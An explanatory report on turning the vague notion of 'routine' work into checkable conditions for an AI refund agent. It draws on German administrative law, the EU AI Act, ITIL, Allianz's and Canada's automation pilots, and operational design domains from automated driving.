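Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, limits automation by the type of decision rather than by an amount. It covers administrative acts, which are public authorities' decisions on individual cases, such as granting a permit or charging a fee. An authority may fully automate such a decision only if a legal provision permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of assessment.

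German law distinguishes discretion (*Ermessen*) from a margin of assessment (*Beurteilungsspielraum*). An authority has discretion when the law lets it choose among several lawful outcomes, typically by saying that it "may" do something. It has a margin of assessment when it must judge whether a legal requirement applies and the courts review that judgement only in part. Examiners grading an oral examination have such a margin because a court cannot repeat the examination.

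Whether a decision can be fully automated under Section 35a therefore doesn't depend on the stakes. An authority could automate a fee of €50,000 that follows from a fixed formula, if a legal provision allows it. Many people would consider waiving a €20 fee more routine, but the authority could not fully automate that decision if, under the law, it "may" waive the fee in cases of hardship.

The test is easy to apply to a company's own policy. Suppose the shop's policy is that staff "may offer a partial refund for damaged goods". This clause gives discretion, because an employee has to decide whether to offer a refund and how much to pay. The policy could instead be that a customer gets 20% back if the warehouse has recorded a dent. The agent could apply that clause without making any choices, although somebody in the warehouse would still have to decide what counts as a dent.

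Many German statutes contain broad terms that the courts interpret in full, leaving the authority no margin of assessment. Trade law, for example, requires authorities to bar a trader whose conduct shows "unreliability". Legally, the word has one correct application in each case, and a court can substitute its own view for the authority's. The word is still vague in the ordinary sense, and two officials may disagree about a trader with three unpaid tax bills. Such a term does not by itself fail the test in section 35a, although an authority would still need a legal provision that permits automation. The test depends on who has the final say on a word's meaning, not on whether software can check it.

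Section 24 of the same German Act requires an authority that uses automated systems to consider relevant facts about the individual case that the person has supplied and that the automated procedure would not pick up. The German tax code allows fully automated assessments as long as there is no reason for an official to handle the case. "Reason" is vague, but the code names one definite trigger. If taxpayers use a designated field on the return to enter information that they think an official should see, the relevant part of the case goes to a person. A shop could copy this with a button that lets customers ask for a member of staff. The button would help honest customers whose cases do not fit the conditions, but it would not stop dishonest ones, who have no reason to press it.

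### "Narrow procedural" tasks in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act works from the other end, by defining which systems are high risk. Annex III of the Act lists uses in eight areas, including employment, education, essential services and law enforcement. A system intended for one of these uses is normally high risk, and its provider has to meet requirements on matters such as accuracy and human oversight. Article 6(3) exempts a system that poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, provided it is intended to do at least one of the following:

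- perform a narrow procedural task, such as turning free text into structured data;
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed, such as the wording of a drafted letter;
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing human assessment, such as flagging that a teacher's grades differ from that teacher's usual pattern;
- prepare for an assessment, for example by indexing or translating the files.

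A system that profiles people, meaning that it automatically evaluates personal characteristics such as their behaviour or work performance, cannot use the exemption.

An amending law in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the obligations for systems listed in Annex III, according to Legal 500's article *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the new date as 2 December 2027.

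The European Commission published the most recent guidance, its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), for consultation in May. The law firm Cuatrecasas reports that the Commission wants providers to interpret the four conditions narrowly because they are exceptions to protective rules. Another law firm, Freshfields, lists converting unstructured data into structured data and sorting documents into predefined classes as examples of narrow procedural tasks.

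A human reviewer does not by itself make a system low risk. The European Commission's draft states that a provider cannot exempt a system "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement". Classification depends on what the system is for, and the Act already requires human oversight of high-risk systems. *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), an article on the legal blog Data Protection Report, adds that the type of human involvement can still help to show that a task is procedural or preparatory. For example, if software indexes the files and a person then makes the whole assessment, that is evidence that the software only prepared the case.

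Under the draft, a provider also can't divide a high-risk system into harmless-looking parts. If several components together materially influence a decision about a person, the draft treats them as one system, and the same applies to agents that work through linked actions. For example, an agent might convert job applications into a table, remove duplicates and rank the candidates. Converting the applications would look like a narrow procedural task on its own, but here it feeds the ranking, so the whole agent is high risk. The draft allows for procedural components that are "genuinely separable" and do not feed outputs that materially influence the case.

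The same reasoning applies to any agent that makes a series of tool calls. Looking up an order, reading a returns log and sending an amount to the payment system may each seem simple, but together they determine whether a customer gets a refund. An organisation that approves each step separately may never have considered the refund decision itself.

A provider applies the Article 6(3) exemption before selling the system or putting it into use, based on the system's intended purpose. The result is the same whether the next case involves €5 or €5,000, so it can't be used to decide which cases an agent should take. The exemption also matters only for the uses listed in Annex III, which include assessing a customer's creditworthiness but not paying shop refunds. Its terms "narrow", "preparatory" and "materially influence" remain open to interpretation. The Commission's examples help with tasks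 that closely resemble them, but providers have to judge the rest.

### Pre-approved changes in IT

IT departments have long had a category for work that needs no fresh approval. ITIL, a widely used body of guidance on running IT services, calls it the standard change. The 2011 edition defines this as a change that is authorised in advance, low risk, relatively common and carried out by a set procedure, and gives resetting a password as an example. ITIL 4, published from 2019, keeps "low risk" but replaces "relatively common" with "well understood" and "fully documented". This removes frequency as a sign of safety, which avoids part of the confusion in the word "routine".

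A standard change starts as an ordinary one:

1. A team writes down a procedure, for instance for installing a monthly security update on office laptops.
2. The people responsible for approving changes assess its risks and authorise the procedure.
3. Staff then carry it out each month without asking again, and keep a record.
4. If anyone alters the procedure, it goes through the assessment again.

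Here people judge once, in advance, whether the work is low risk. The person who installs the update in June only has to follow the steps. An agent working this way would not have to decide in each case whether its own action is routine. Software could check that it is using the current version of an approved procedure, with the permitted tools.

The ITIL definition sets no threshold for "low", so one company may pre-approve restarting a server while another requires a meeting first. If the documented restart procedure doesn't specify which servers it covers, steps that are harmless on a test machine could stop a shop from taking payments. An organisation that borrows the standard change should therefore state in the approval which targets are permitted, how to reverse the change, and which signs should make staff stop.

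### What each definition fixes

The definitions replace the vague word at different points, and each leaves something for people or models to interpret:

| Definition | What it fixes | When the test applies | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small EU payments (Articles 11 and 16) | Amount, with a running total or count | At each payment | How to group the conditions |
| Low-risk EU payments (Article 18) | Amount and measured fraud rate | At each payment, using quarterly fraud figures | "Abnormal", "unusual", "high-risk location" |
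| Section 35a in Germany | Type of decision | When lawmakers permit automation | Broad terms that courts interpret in full |
| Article 6(3) of the AI Act | Type of task | Before the system enters use | "Narrow", "preparatory", "materially influence" |
| Standard change in ITIL | Procedure | When the organisation approves the procedure | "Low risk", "well understood" |

Of these, only Article 18 withdraws a permission automatically when results get worse. An authority could apply section 35a correctly and still run a system that miscalculates fees, and an IT team could repeat a standard change that fails one time in ten until somebody decided to review it. Article 18 can work this way because providers handle enough similar payments to measure a rate. An agent that handles 30 unusual contracts a year would produce too few results for a quarterly rate to mean much, so its organisation would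 have to base the agent's limits more on the type of decision or the procedure.

The choice between these approaches changes which cases the agent handles. If the only test were a $500 limit, the agent could handle the shop's customer with the cracked $35 kettle but not the one who returned the unopened $1,400 camera. A test based on discretion reverses the result if the policy obliges the shop to refund unopened goods that arrive back in time. The camera refund then requires no discretion, but a member of staff still has to decide whether a photograph is enough for the kettle. Requiring both tests would send both customers to staff, and the camera's owner would wait for a person to confirm a return already recorded in the warehouse log.

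## From the vague word to a list of checkable conditions

No existing definition specifies which refunds a shop's agent may pay alone, so the shop has to write its own conditions. It can start from past cases, which experienced employees have already sorted by intuition. The shop labels a sample of these cases, finds out what separates the disputed ones from the rest, chooses an observable condition for each difference, and tests every condition before the agent goes live.

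### Step 1: Label past cases

The shop draws 200 past refund requests and gives them to two employees who know the work well. Each labels every request "routine" or "not routine" and notes a brief reason. They work separately, because people who discuss a word together can agree on it without noticing that they mean different things, as Sherman Kent's colleagues did with "serious possibility".

The employees should see only what a clerk could have seen on the day of the request, so that hindsight does not affect the labels. The sample should include requests that staff refused or passed to a manager, since a limit has to catch cases like those. It should leave out requests from before the last change to the returns policy.

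Suppose the labels come out like this:

| | Second employee: routine | Second employee: not routine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First employee: routine | 120 | 20 | 140 |
| First employee: not routine | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Total | 140 | 60 | 200 |

The employees agree on 160 of the 200 requests, or 80%. Some of that agreement would occur even if they labelled at random, because both call most requests routine. Cohen's kappa, a statistic named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this:

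*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement to expect by chance. The calculation runs as follows:

1. Observed agreement is (120 + 40) ÷ 200 = 0.80.
2. Each employee calls 140 of the 200 requests routine, a rate of 0.70. Two people labelling at random at that rate would both say "routine" in 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49 of cases and both say "not routine" in 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09.
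3. Chance agreement is therefore 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58.
4. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58) = 0.22 ÷ 0.42, or about 0.52.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so these employees achieved about half of the possible agreement beyond chance. By a common rule of thumb, this is "moderate" agreement, though that word is as vague as "routine". With only 200 cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.39 to 0.66, so a small difference in kappa between two teams may be due to chance.

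Of the 140 requests that the first employee would have left to the agent, the second wanted a person to see 20, or one in seven. This simpler figure is more relevant to what the agent should be permitted to do.

Kappa can mislead when nearly every case gets the same label. If both employees had said "routine" in 180 of 200 cases and disagreed on the other 20, with each calling 10 of those routine, they would have agreed on 90% of cases. But the agreement expected by chance would have been 90.5%, so kappa would have been slightly below zero. The shop should keep the whole table as well as the score. Even a high kappa would not make "routine" a usable limit, because two colleagues who trained together may agree out of a shared habit that software cannot look up.

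### Step 2: Find out what separates the disputed cases

The two employees now go through the 40 disputed requests together. It is more productive to ask each of them which fact would have to be different for the label to change than to ask who was right, which would probably start an argument about the word. The employee who rejected the cracked kettle might have accepted it if the warehouse had received the pieces, so that dispute is about evidence. The dispute over the $1,400 camera is about money, since the employee who rejected it might have accepted the same return at $100.

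Sorted by these answers, the 40 requests might fall into the following groups:

| Property | What the employees disagreed about | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness of evidence | Whether a photograph can replace a returned item | 15 |
| Stakes | Whether a fully documented refund can still be too large | 11 |
| Need for judgement | How much to pay for partial damage, or whether to forgive a late return | 8 |
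| Reversibility | Whether to send money to a card other than the one that paid | 4 |
| None | One employee had misread the file | 2 |

Frequency is missing from the table, although it is the most literal meaning of "routine". If neither employee ever gives frequency as a reason, the shop can leave it out.

The shop can also draw conditions from the cases on which both employees agreed. The 40 requests that both kept from the agent are a good source of exclusions, such as orders that the customer is already disputing with the bank. In the 120 that both called routine, the shop should look for facts that never vary. Perhaps no refund in that group exceeded what the customer had paid. A clerk would not think to mention this, but it needs to be a condition because an agent that misreads an order could propose a refund larger than the purchase.

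The employees' labels show which questions somebody has to answer, and the person responsible for refunds then answers them. The shop doesn't have to follow the labels. A manager may decide that a complete warehouse record makes the amount irrelevant, or that a photograph is never enough.

### Step 3: Choose a condition for each property

Software can't look up "stakes" or "completeness of evidence" in a database, so for each property the shop needs a value that software can look up and that usually goes with that property. Seven types of condition cover most office tasks. For each condition, the shop should know who supplies the value and whether the customer or the agent can change it.

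| Type | Refund example | Stands in for | Who supplies the value | Who could alter it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | At most $___ | Stakes | The agent, in the tool call | The agent, though it is also the sum the shop pays |
| Eligibility | Product is on an approved list | Need for judgement | Staff who keep the catalogue | The agent, if it can edit the catalogue |
| Verified record | Warehouse has logged the return | Completeness of evidence | Warehouse staff | The customer, who packs the box |
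| Exclusion list | No fraud review is open | Known need for judgement | Fraud and legal staff | The customer, by opening a new account |
| Time window | Returned within ___ days | Completeness of evidence | The carrier's scans | The customer, by choosing when to post |
| Account history | At most ___ refunds in ___ days | Stakes over many cases | The payment system | Both, since every refund adds to it |
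| Ability to undo | Staff can cancel for ___ hours | Reversibility | The payment system | The agent, if it can choose another way to pay |

An amount limit compares two numbers, and the agent should supply only one of them. In Auth0's sample code for a support agent with a $50 refund limit, the stored permission contains the limit and each request supplies the refund amount, so a $75 refund fails. If a request also includes a limit, the stored one overrides it, so the agent cannot raise its own limit. Understating the refund doesn't help the agent either, provided the software pays exactly the amount it checked. As with the EU's small payments, an amount limit usually also needs a running total or count, which is a condition on account history.

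Eligibility conditions replace case-by-case judgement with one decision for a whole category. Somebody decides once that the agent may refund unopened kettles but not personalised mugs, and software then reads the category from the catalogue. Eligibility can also depend on whose order it is. In Auth0's example, an agent may refund an order only if it belongs to a customer with whom the agent has an active support ticket. This prevents an agent that has misread an order number from refunding a stranger's purchase that meets every other condition.

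A verified record is an entry in a system the organisation trusts, matched to the present case and recent enough to rely on. A trustworthy warehouse log may still not match the case, for example if it shows that the customer returned a kettle but not which of two kettles. The software should therefore match on the order and item numbers instead of the customer's name. Even a matched record can be wrong, as happened when the warehouse logged every box of bricks as a return.

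An exclusion list can let a case through when information is missing. If the fraud team forgets to list an account, the account passes the check and the agent may pay. A condition that requires positive evidence, such as a logged return, fails when the warehouse forgets to log it, so a person sees the case. Exclusion lists are therefore a poor substitute for positive evidence, but they are well suited to dangers that staff already know about.

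The shop has to specify which events start and end a time window. "Within 30 days" could be counted from the order or the delivery, and to the day the customer posts the parcel or the day the warehouse opens it. The carrier's scans provide dates that neither the customer nor the agent writes.

The customer shapes the account history by shopping and returning things, so a patient fraudster can build up a good one. The agent also adds to it with every refund it pays. The refund count should come from the payment system, not the agent's case notes.

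The shop can sometimes make an action reversible by delaying it. It can't simply take back money that has reached a customer's card, but it can hold each refund for some hours so that staff can cancel it. The software then has to repeat its checks just before releasing the money.

### Step 4: Test each condition

Before the agent goes live, the shop checks that every draft condition is observable, meaning that its value is available when the agent acts, the agent does not write that value, and everyone who checks it gets the same answer. The software must also log the value, its source and the time of the check.

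The refund amount is the one exception, since the agent writes it but the payment system pays that same amount. The shop can often reword a condition that fails:

| First attempt | Why it fails | Possible replacement |
|---|---|---|
| The customer will not dispute the charge | Nobody knows yet | The bank has reported no dispute on this order |
| The item is unused | Two people may disagree | Warehouse staff have recorded the seal as unbroken |
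| The account has few recent refunds | "Few" and "recent" have no fixed meaning | The payment system shows at most ___ refunds in ___ days |

The checkable conditions are narrower than the vague words they replace. Jackets have no seal, for example, so requiring an intact seal would send every returned jacket to a person unless the shop finds another sign that a jacket is unworn.

Old files make it easy to overestimate how much data an agent would have had. A past case may now have a complete warehouse record that staff entered three days after the customer asked for the money. An agent handling that request on the first day would have found the field empty. The shop should check both whether each value is in the system now and when it was entered.

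To check whether people get the same answer, the shop can give the two employees the 40 disputed requests again and ask them whether each draft condition holds, rather than whether the request is routine. They should now agree almost every time, and any condition they still disagree on needs rewording.

The log has to keep the value itself because records change. An auditor who looks up an account's refund count in June won't see what the count was when the agent paid a refund in March.

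### Allianz's "simple claim"

The insurer Allianz has turned "simple" into conditions of several of these types. Its *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes Project Nemo, a system of seven AI agents launched in Australia in July 2025. When storms cut the power, food spoils in people's refrigerators, and many small claims for it arrive while staff are busy with damaged houses. An Allianz manager calls such a claim simple from the customer's perspective, although processing it could take four days or more.

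Allianz restricted Nemo to one kind of loss, spoiled food, and to claims under A$500. Its account follows an imaginary customer, Laura, who loses A$250 worth of food in a 20-hour power cut in Adelaide. A planning agent starts the work and a security agent oversees it. The remaining steps are these:

1. One agent checks that Laura's policy covers food spoiled in severe weather.
2. Another confirms that a weather event matches the claim.
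3. A third looks for signs of fraud.
4. A fourth works out the payment.
5. A fifth writes a summary of what the others decided, and an employee reads it and decides whether to pay.

The type of loss is an eligibility condition, and the policy is a verified record. The weather record is the best choice of check because neither Laura nor the agents write it. It is still indirect evidence, since a storm over Adelaide doesn't prove that Laura's street lost power. The electricity company's outage records would come closer. None of these checks establishes what was in the refrigerator, so Allianz relies heavily on the A$500 limit to cap what a false claim can gain. Allianz does not name the signs of fraud that its agent looks for, so that check is about as vague as "abnormal" in the EU's payment rules.

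Allianz reports that the system cut the time to process and settle these claims by 80% and that a claim reaches the employee in under five minutes, but it doesn't report how often the recommendations are wrong. In an April award announcement, Allianz Australia (2026) described the system as piloted in Australia. Nemo's conditions determine which claims are prepared quickly, while an employee decides every payment. A badly chosen condition would therefore do less harm than in a system that pays on its own, though the employee does start from a summary that an agent wrote.

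Allianz is considering the same approach for travel delays and "simple auto claims". Flight records could independently confirm many delays. For car claims, the company would first have to define "simple" again.

### Routine visa applications in Canada

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) derived some of its conditions from officers' past decisions. *Developing guidance for the responsible use of artificial intelligence in decision-making* (McEvenue and Mann, 2021) describes the pilot, which began in 2018 with online visitor visa applications from China and India. McEvenue worked for IRCC and Mann for Justice Canada. IRCC chose visitor visas partly because the stakes are lower than in permanent residence applications, and partly because it had plenty of structured data.

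For China, the department's data scientists trained a model on more than 180,000 applications that the Beijing office had decided between 2015 and 2017. They looked for factors that had led officers to approve almost unanimously, and a senior officer reviewed the resulting rules. The shop's labelling exercise is similar but far smaller, and two people label each case. The department presumably had one decision per application, so "almost unanimously" would mean that officers approved nearly everyone with the same features.

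Officers also wrote their own rules. Meurrens Law's *Artificial Intelligence and Canadian Immigration*, an article by an immigration law firm that draws on released government files, says the system applied the Beijing office's rules before the model's. The model was a decision tree, which repeatedly splits applications into smaller groups, using one fact for each split. If officers had approved nearly everyone in a final group, the facts that defined that group could become an if-then rule.

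McEvenue and Mann describe what happened to a new application:

1. The system set aside any application with a listed sign of complexity, such as travelling with a minor, for an officer to handle in full.
2. It sorted the others into three bins by complexity.
3. It approved eligibility, meaning that the applicant met the requirements for the visa, for applications in the low-complexity categories.
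4. An officer then checked admissibility, which covers matters such as security and criminal records.

The system never refused anyone. IRCC (2022) announced that it was extending the approach to all visitor visa applications from outside Canada. As an example of a routine case, it cited certain applicants it had approved to visit in the past ten years. That example combines account history with a time window, and the department can check both in its own records.

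#### How well the rules matched officers' decisions

When McEvenue and Mann wrote, the system had sorted over 160,000 applications and approved eligibility in more than 55,000, about a third. Officers reviewed a random 10% of processed cases each day and agreed with the system 99.5% of the time. If that rate holds for the approvals, officers would have disagreed with about 275 of the 55,000.

The rules pick out applications that officers almost always approve, so high agreement is expected. As in the shop's example, this makes the 99.5% less impressive than it looks. The figure also measures only agreement with officers, who may have been wrong. The department tried to address this by feeding back what data it could obtain on approved visitors who later broke the terms of their stay.

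The figure also leaves out needless escalations. For visitor records, which let people extend a visit, IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications* says officers approve most of the applications that the tool does not treat as routine. Some of those probably didn't need a full review.

Past decisions can also reflect past prejudice. Bellissimo Law Group, in a brief to the Canadian Parliament, objects that these tools use data from officers' decisions despite continuing concerns about racism in the immigration system. IRCC has lawyers, policy experts, officers and data analysts review each rule before use. They can strike out a rule that mentions a protected characteristic, but a neutral-looking fact that correlates with one is harder to spot. A shop whose clerks have long distrusted customers from certain neighbourhoods would have the same problem if it used their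 past decisions as labels.

#### What the published assessments add

Canadian federal departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a scored questionnaire, for systems that make or support decisions about the public. IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023) covers two tools for work permit applications made inside Canada, which use only rules written by staff and no machine learning. The department checks applicants' data for gaps, inconsistencies and outdated entries, and the tools do not use low-quality data. Much of the data is independent of the tools but comes from the applicants' own forms and documents, and they have an interest in the outcome. Records from the border agency, doctors and other governments provide a partial check.

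The assessment records "yes" both to whether the stakes of these decisions are very high and to whether the system makes assessments that require judgement or discretion. The department nevertheless calls the applications it approves this way "routine". The word here describes how straightforward the application is, and the user manual warns officers that the bins do not indicate an applicant's risk.

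A later assessment defines the word more tightly, as an application that meets all the non-discretionary requirements in immigration law, according to Immigration News Canada's *Canada's New Automation Tool To Fast-Track Study Permit Extensions* (2025). Anything with missing data or anomalies goes to an officer. This is close to the German test that bars full automation of discretionary decisions. The department also excluded training data from before 2024 because the rules for international students changed around the start of that year.

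If the work permit tools give routine applicants faster answers, applicants with unusual files may wait longer by comparison. The 2023 assessment overlooks this when it argues that the tools cause no negative impacts because they only approve applications. IRCC's *Examine Differential Outcomes in Processing Times* (2023) concerns a recommendation to look into such differences.

Outsiders cannot check the conditions because IRCC keeps the rules secret to prevent fraud. *Peer Review of the International Experience Canada Work Permit Eligibility Model* shows that IRCC also leaves the rules out of its officers' user manual for another work permit tool, so that they do not rely on the tool's answer. Instead, staff review a random sample of applications in full twice a week. A shop has a similar choice about whether to disclose its refund rules, since customers who know the limit can claim just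 below it, but honest customers would like to know what to send.

With most of these tools, a person still makes the final decision. IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department* lists two exceptions that can grant some applications outright, one for electronic travel authorisations and one for an emergency programme for Ukrainians. Both use only rules that officers developed. The tools with rules derived from past decisions go no further than eligibility, and an officer decides the rest.

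### The refund agent's conditions

The shop can follow Canada in letting the agent approve or escalate a request but never refuse it. Its draft list, with the numbers still blank, looks like this:

| Condition for paying without asking | Source |
|---|---|
| The order belongs to the account from which the customer wrote | Login record, order system |
| The product is on the list of goods the agent may refund | Product catalogue |
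| The refund is at most $___, and no more than the customer paid for the item less any earlier refund | Tool call, order system, payment system |
| The warehouse has logged this item from this order as received, with its seal unbroken | Warehouse log |
| The carrier collected the return at most ___ days after delivering the order | Carrier's scans |
| The account has had at most ___ refunds, totalling at most $___, in the past ___ days, including this one | Payment system |
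| The money goes to the card that paid, after a hold of ___ hours in which staff can cancel | Tool call, payment system |
| No bank dispute, fraud review, product recall or legal complaint is open on the order or account | Lists kept by finance, fraud and legal staff |

The cracked kettle goes to staff whatever numbers the shop chooses. A relative's request for a dead customer's refund also goes to staff if the money would have to go to a different card. The unopened camera meets the warehouse condition, and the carrier's scans can confirm that it came back in time. Whether the agent may refund it depends on the figure in the third row and on whether the shop allows larger refunds when the record is this complete.

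## Combining the conditions into an operating envelope

The shop has drafted eight conditions but has not yet decided what should happen to a refund that meets only seven. The simplest rule is that the agent may pay only if all eight hold. The conditions then form the agent's operating envelope, the full set of conditions under which it may act alone.

Formally, let *S* be all the situations the agent could meet. In any situation *s*, each condition *c* is true, false or unknown. The envelope *E* is the set of situations in which every condition is true:

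*E* = {*s* in *S* : *c*₁(*s*), *c*₂(*s*), …, *c*ₙ(*s*) are all true}

ASAM, a standards body for the car industry, compares this kind of definition to a database query that returns only the situations that meet all the conditions. A refund falls outside the envelope if any of the eight conditions is false or unknown.

Adding an alternative with "or" can only enlarge the envelope, and adding a condition with "and" can only shrink it. Several conditions can shrink it quickly, even if each excludes few cases. If each of eight conditions held for 95% of refund requests, independently of the others, all eight would hold for only about 66% (0.95⁸), and about a third of the requests would go to staff. In practice, conditions often fail together, so fewer requests would go to staff.

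Let *A* be the set of situations in which no person needs to see the refund. Cases in *E* but not in *A* are wrongly admitted, and cases in *A* but not in *E* are needlessly escalated. Nobody can write *A* down, so the shop has to look for places where *E* is likely to differ from *A*.

### What the definition leaves open

Some situations involve a fact that no condition covers. Suppose a customer returns an unopened heater and writes that another heater of the same model caught fire in her mother's flat. The shop has not recalled the product, and all eight conditions hold. The agent correctly pays the refund, and nobody at the shop reads about the fire.

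Two values can also be acceptable separately but dangerous together. In one of ASAM's examples, a car may drive itself in heavy rain only below 60 km/h, but may go faster in dry weather. The shop might accept new accounts and expensive products but worry about an expensive return from an account opened last week, because that fits the trick with the bricks. The shop could add the condition "if the account is less than ___ days old, the refund is at most $___". This is still a single true-or-false condition, because it means the same as "the account is at least ___ days old or the refund is at most $___".

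Eight conditions form 28 pairs, which two employees could go through in an afternoon. They also form 56 groups of three, which few shops will check by hand.

Combinations are harder to see when several agents share a task. The World Economic Forum says that an agent called by another agent should have only the permissions that both agents have. If a complaints agent with a $50 limit calls a refund agent with a $100 limit, the refund is therefore limited to $50. This prevents one agent from using another's authority, but it does not cover everything they can do together. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a chain in which one agent retrieves data, a second prepares a transaction and a third submits it. Together they complete an action that none could perform alone, so the paper recommends testing the whole system.

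The definition also describes only a single moment in a task. Conditions that held at one tool call may have failed by the next, as with the trading agent's queued order, so the enforcement point has to repeat its checks at every call that changes something. If the bank reports a dispute after the agent has marked the camera as refunded but before it sends the money, the shop also has to decide what to do with the half-finished task.

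### The operational design domain

Engineers working on automated driving have had to deal with all of these problems. A system may drive well on a dry motorway but badly in snow, so its developer has to state where and when it may drive. SAE International, an engineering society, defines a system's operational design domain in its standard J3016 as the conditions under which the system is specifically designed to function, including restrictions on weather, place, time of day, traffic and type of road.

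ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), usually cited by its number, ISO 34503, provides a taxonomy for writing such a domain. It divides the conditions into three groups:

- scenery, such as lanes, junctions, road surfaces and temporary structures;
- environmental conditions, such as rainfall, wind, lighting and connectivity;
- dynamic elements, meaning other road users and the vehicle itself.

The standard also covers the format of the definition, such as how to include, exclude or conditionally allow something and how to draw objective boundaries. It applies mainly to systems at levels 3 and 4 of SAE's scale, which can drive themselves only in some conditions. A level 5 system could drive anywhere, so its domain would have no limits.

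A taxonomy works as a checklist. A developer who forgot about fog will find it listed and have to decide whether the car can handle it. Hawkins, in *Defining the operating environment*, is reassured that several published taxonomies overlap substantially, but notes that nobody would claim that any of them is complete. ASAM draws the same distinction. A definition can be complete relative to a taxonomy, because its author can mark every item as inside or outside, but the taxonomy can never list everything on the road.

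The design domain describes the conditions a system is designed to handle, which may differ from the conditions where it will be used. ISO calls the latter the target operational domain. ASAM gives the example of a city with dense traffic, cyclists, fog and snow, and a vehicle that can handle only medium traffic, no cyclists, sun and rain. Comparing the two definitions shows that the vehicle may not drive itself in that city. The vehicle's top speed of 50 km/h is acceptable even though the city's traffic reaches 60 km/h, because the vehicle only has to cope with faster traffic and does not have to match its speed.

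The shop can make the same comparison before launch by checking last month's requests against its draft conditions. The share of requests that falls outside those conditions is an estimate of how much work staff will still handle.

#### Where the comparison with office work breaks

Office work has no agreed taxonomy, and nobody has published a standard list of the facts that could matter to a refund, so the shop's best substitute is its own record of disputes and unusual cases. Hsu and colleagues have started a taxonomy for finance, with 52 candidate use cases in nine lines of business, and they expect the list to grow. But a use case such as "card disputes" describes what an agent is for, so a bank would still have to work out which facts to check.

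Hsu and colleagues also argue that one set of operating conditions is not enough for an agent, because it can do many more things than carry passengers from one place to another. They add the permitted and prohibited types of action, the agent's level of autonomy, and the controls around it. The refund agent's list already mixes operating conditions, such as "the warehouse has logged the item", with limits on its actions, such as "the money goes to the card that paid".

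Another difference is that customers who learn the refund limits may change their behaviour to fall within them, whereas snow is unaffected by the limits of a car's design domain.

### What the design domain lacked for measurement

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) concluded that a design domain was useful for stating what a manufacturer intended but did not give testers enough to measure. *Automated Driving System Safety Measurement Part 1* (Griffor, Wollman and Greer, 2021) sets out NIST's proposal for an Operating Envelope Specification. NIST describes it as a structured description of the driving environment that supports calculations about how a vehicle performs there.

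Griffor (2021) explains in a set of slides, *Representing Knowledge about Cyber-Physical Systems and IoT*, that data from the road can support a judgement about safety only if testers have measured the operating conditions in a reproducible way that matches the intended domain. "Heavy rain" is too vague for this, but one of ASAM's examples defines it as more than 5 mm an hour with drops larger than 1 mm, which two testers could measure and agree on.

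All manufacturers are also meant to share the same specification, while each chooses its own design domain. Electronics Online's *Cruising toward self-driving cars*, written by a NIST author, compares the design domain to a vehicle's résumé and the specification to the job description that every vehicle should meet.

Griffor divides the specification into three versions, which carry over well to the refund agent:

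| Version | In driving | For the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | A catalogue of possible operating conditions | Every recorded fact that could bear on a refund |
| Nominal | The usual values, such as the dimensions of a road | The warehouse normally logs a parcel on the day it arrives |
| Actual | Current changes and how long they should last | The warehouse scanner is down until noon |

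A shop is most likely to overlook the third version. If the software has a record that the scanner is down until noon, it can hold the morning's refunds and check them again later instead of sending them all to staff.

The measurement problem also applies here. Suppose one agent handles only sealed boxes and pays 1 refund in 1,000 wrongly, while another also handles opened boxes and pays 1 in 200 wrongly. These rates do not show which agent is better because the conditions differ, so the shop has to record the conditions of each refund along with the result.

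Comparing agents at different companies is harder. Anyone with a rain gauge can check the rainfall on a road, but the number of refunds on an account exists only in the shop's records. Another shop might count an exchange as a refund and get a different number for the same customer.

### Allowing only what is listed

Whoever writes an envelope has to decide whether anything it doesn't list is allowed or forbidden. Engineers in automated driving call a definition restrictive if it allows only what it lists, and permissive if it forbids only what it lists. A blank restrictive definition therefore allows nothing, while a blank permissive one allows everything in the taxonomy.

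ASAM recommends considering the restrictive approach for the definition as a whole. It quotes MUSICC, a project that built a catalogue of driving scenarios, which argued that a developer is unlikely to have designed a system for a feature nobody foresaw. A restrictive definition puts such a feature outside the domain, while a permissive one leaves its status unclear. Individual statements can still be permissive, as in "motorways, except when it rains".

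The case for a restrictive envelope is at least as strong for software agents. If the shop starts accepting a new payment method, a restrictive envelope sends refunds by that method to staff until someone adds it to the list, whereas a permissive envelope would let the agent start paying them at once. The shop's exclusion list is permissive, but it can only remove cases that have passed the other conditions.

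Even a restrictive envelope would not have caught the heater case. It excludes unlisted values only for the facts that the software checks, and the software has no field for "the customer mentions a fire". The software would therefore let the payment through, even though the case is plainly outside the domain in MUSICC's terms. The extra instruction to refer odd cases to staff helps here, especially if it explicitly includes any mention of injury or fire.

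Categories can widen the envelope without anyone noticing. In ASAM's language, a statement about a category covers everything below it, so a ban on junctions also bans roundabouts if the taxonomy classes them as junctions. Permissions work the same way, so if the shop allows refunds on "small appliances", any product that someone later files under that heading becomes refundable. A list of individual products avoids this but needs more upkeep.

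### Detecting that a case has left the envelope

According to Hawkins, a developer has to show that the vehicle drives safely inside its defined conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. Detection is limited by the vehicle's sensors. Low sun can blind a camera, for example, so the design domain should specify the lighting. The equivalent for the refund agent would be a message in a language the shop never tested.

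ISO 34503 does not cover requirements for monitoring these conditions, so a developer can define a domain correctly under the standard and still have a car that fails to detect fog. Office software has an advantage because the enforcement point can look up exactly what the warehouse log contains, while a car has to estimate rainfall from imperfect sensors. But the enforcement point can check only what somebody has recorded. A car's sensors may detect a fallen tree that appears on no map, whereas the order system has no record of a heater fault until a person enters it.

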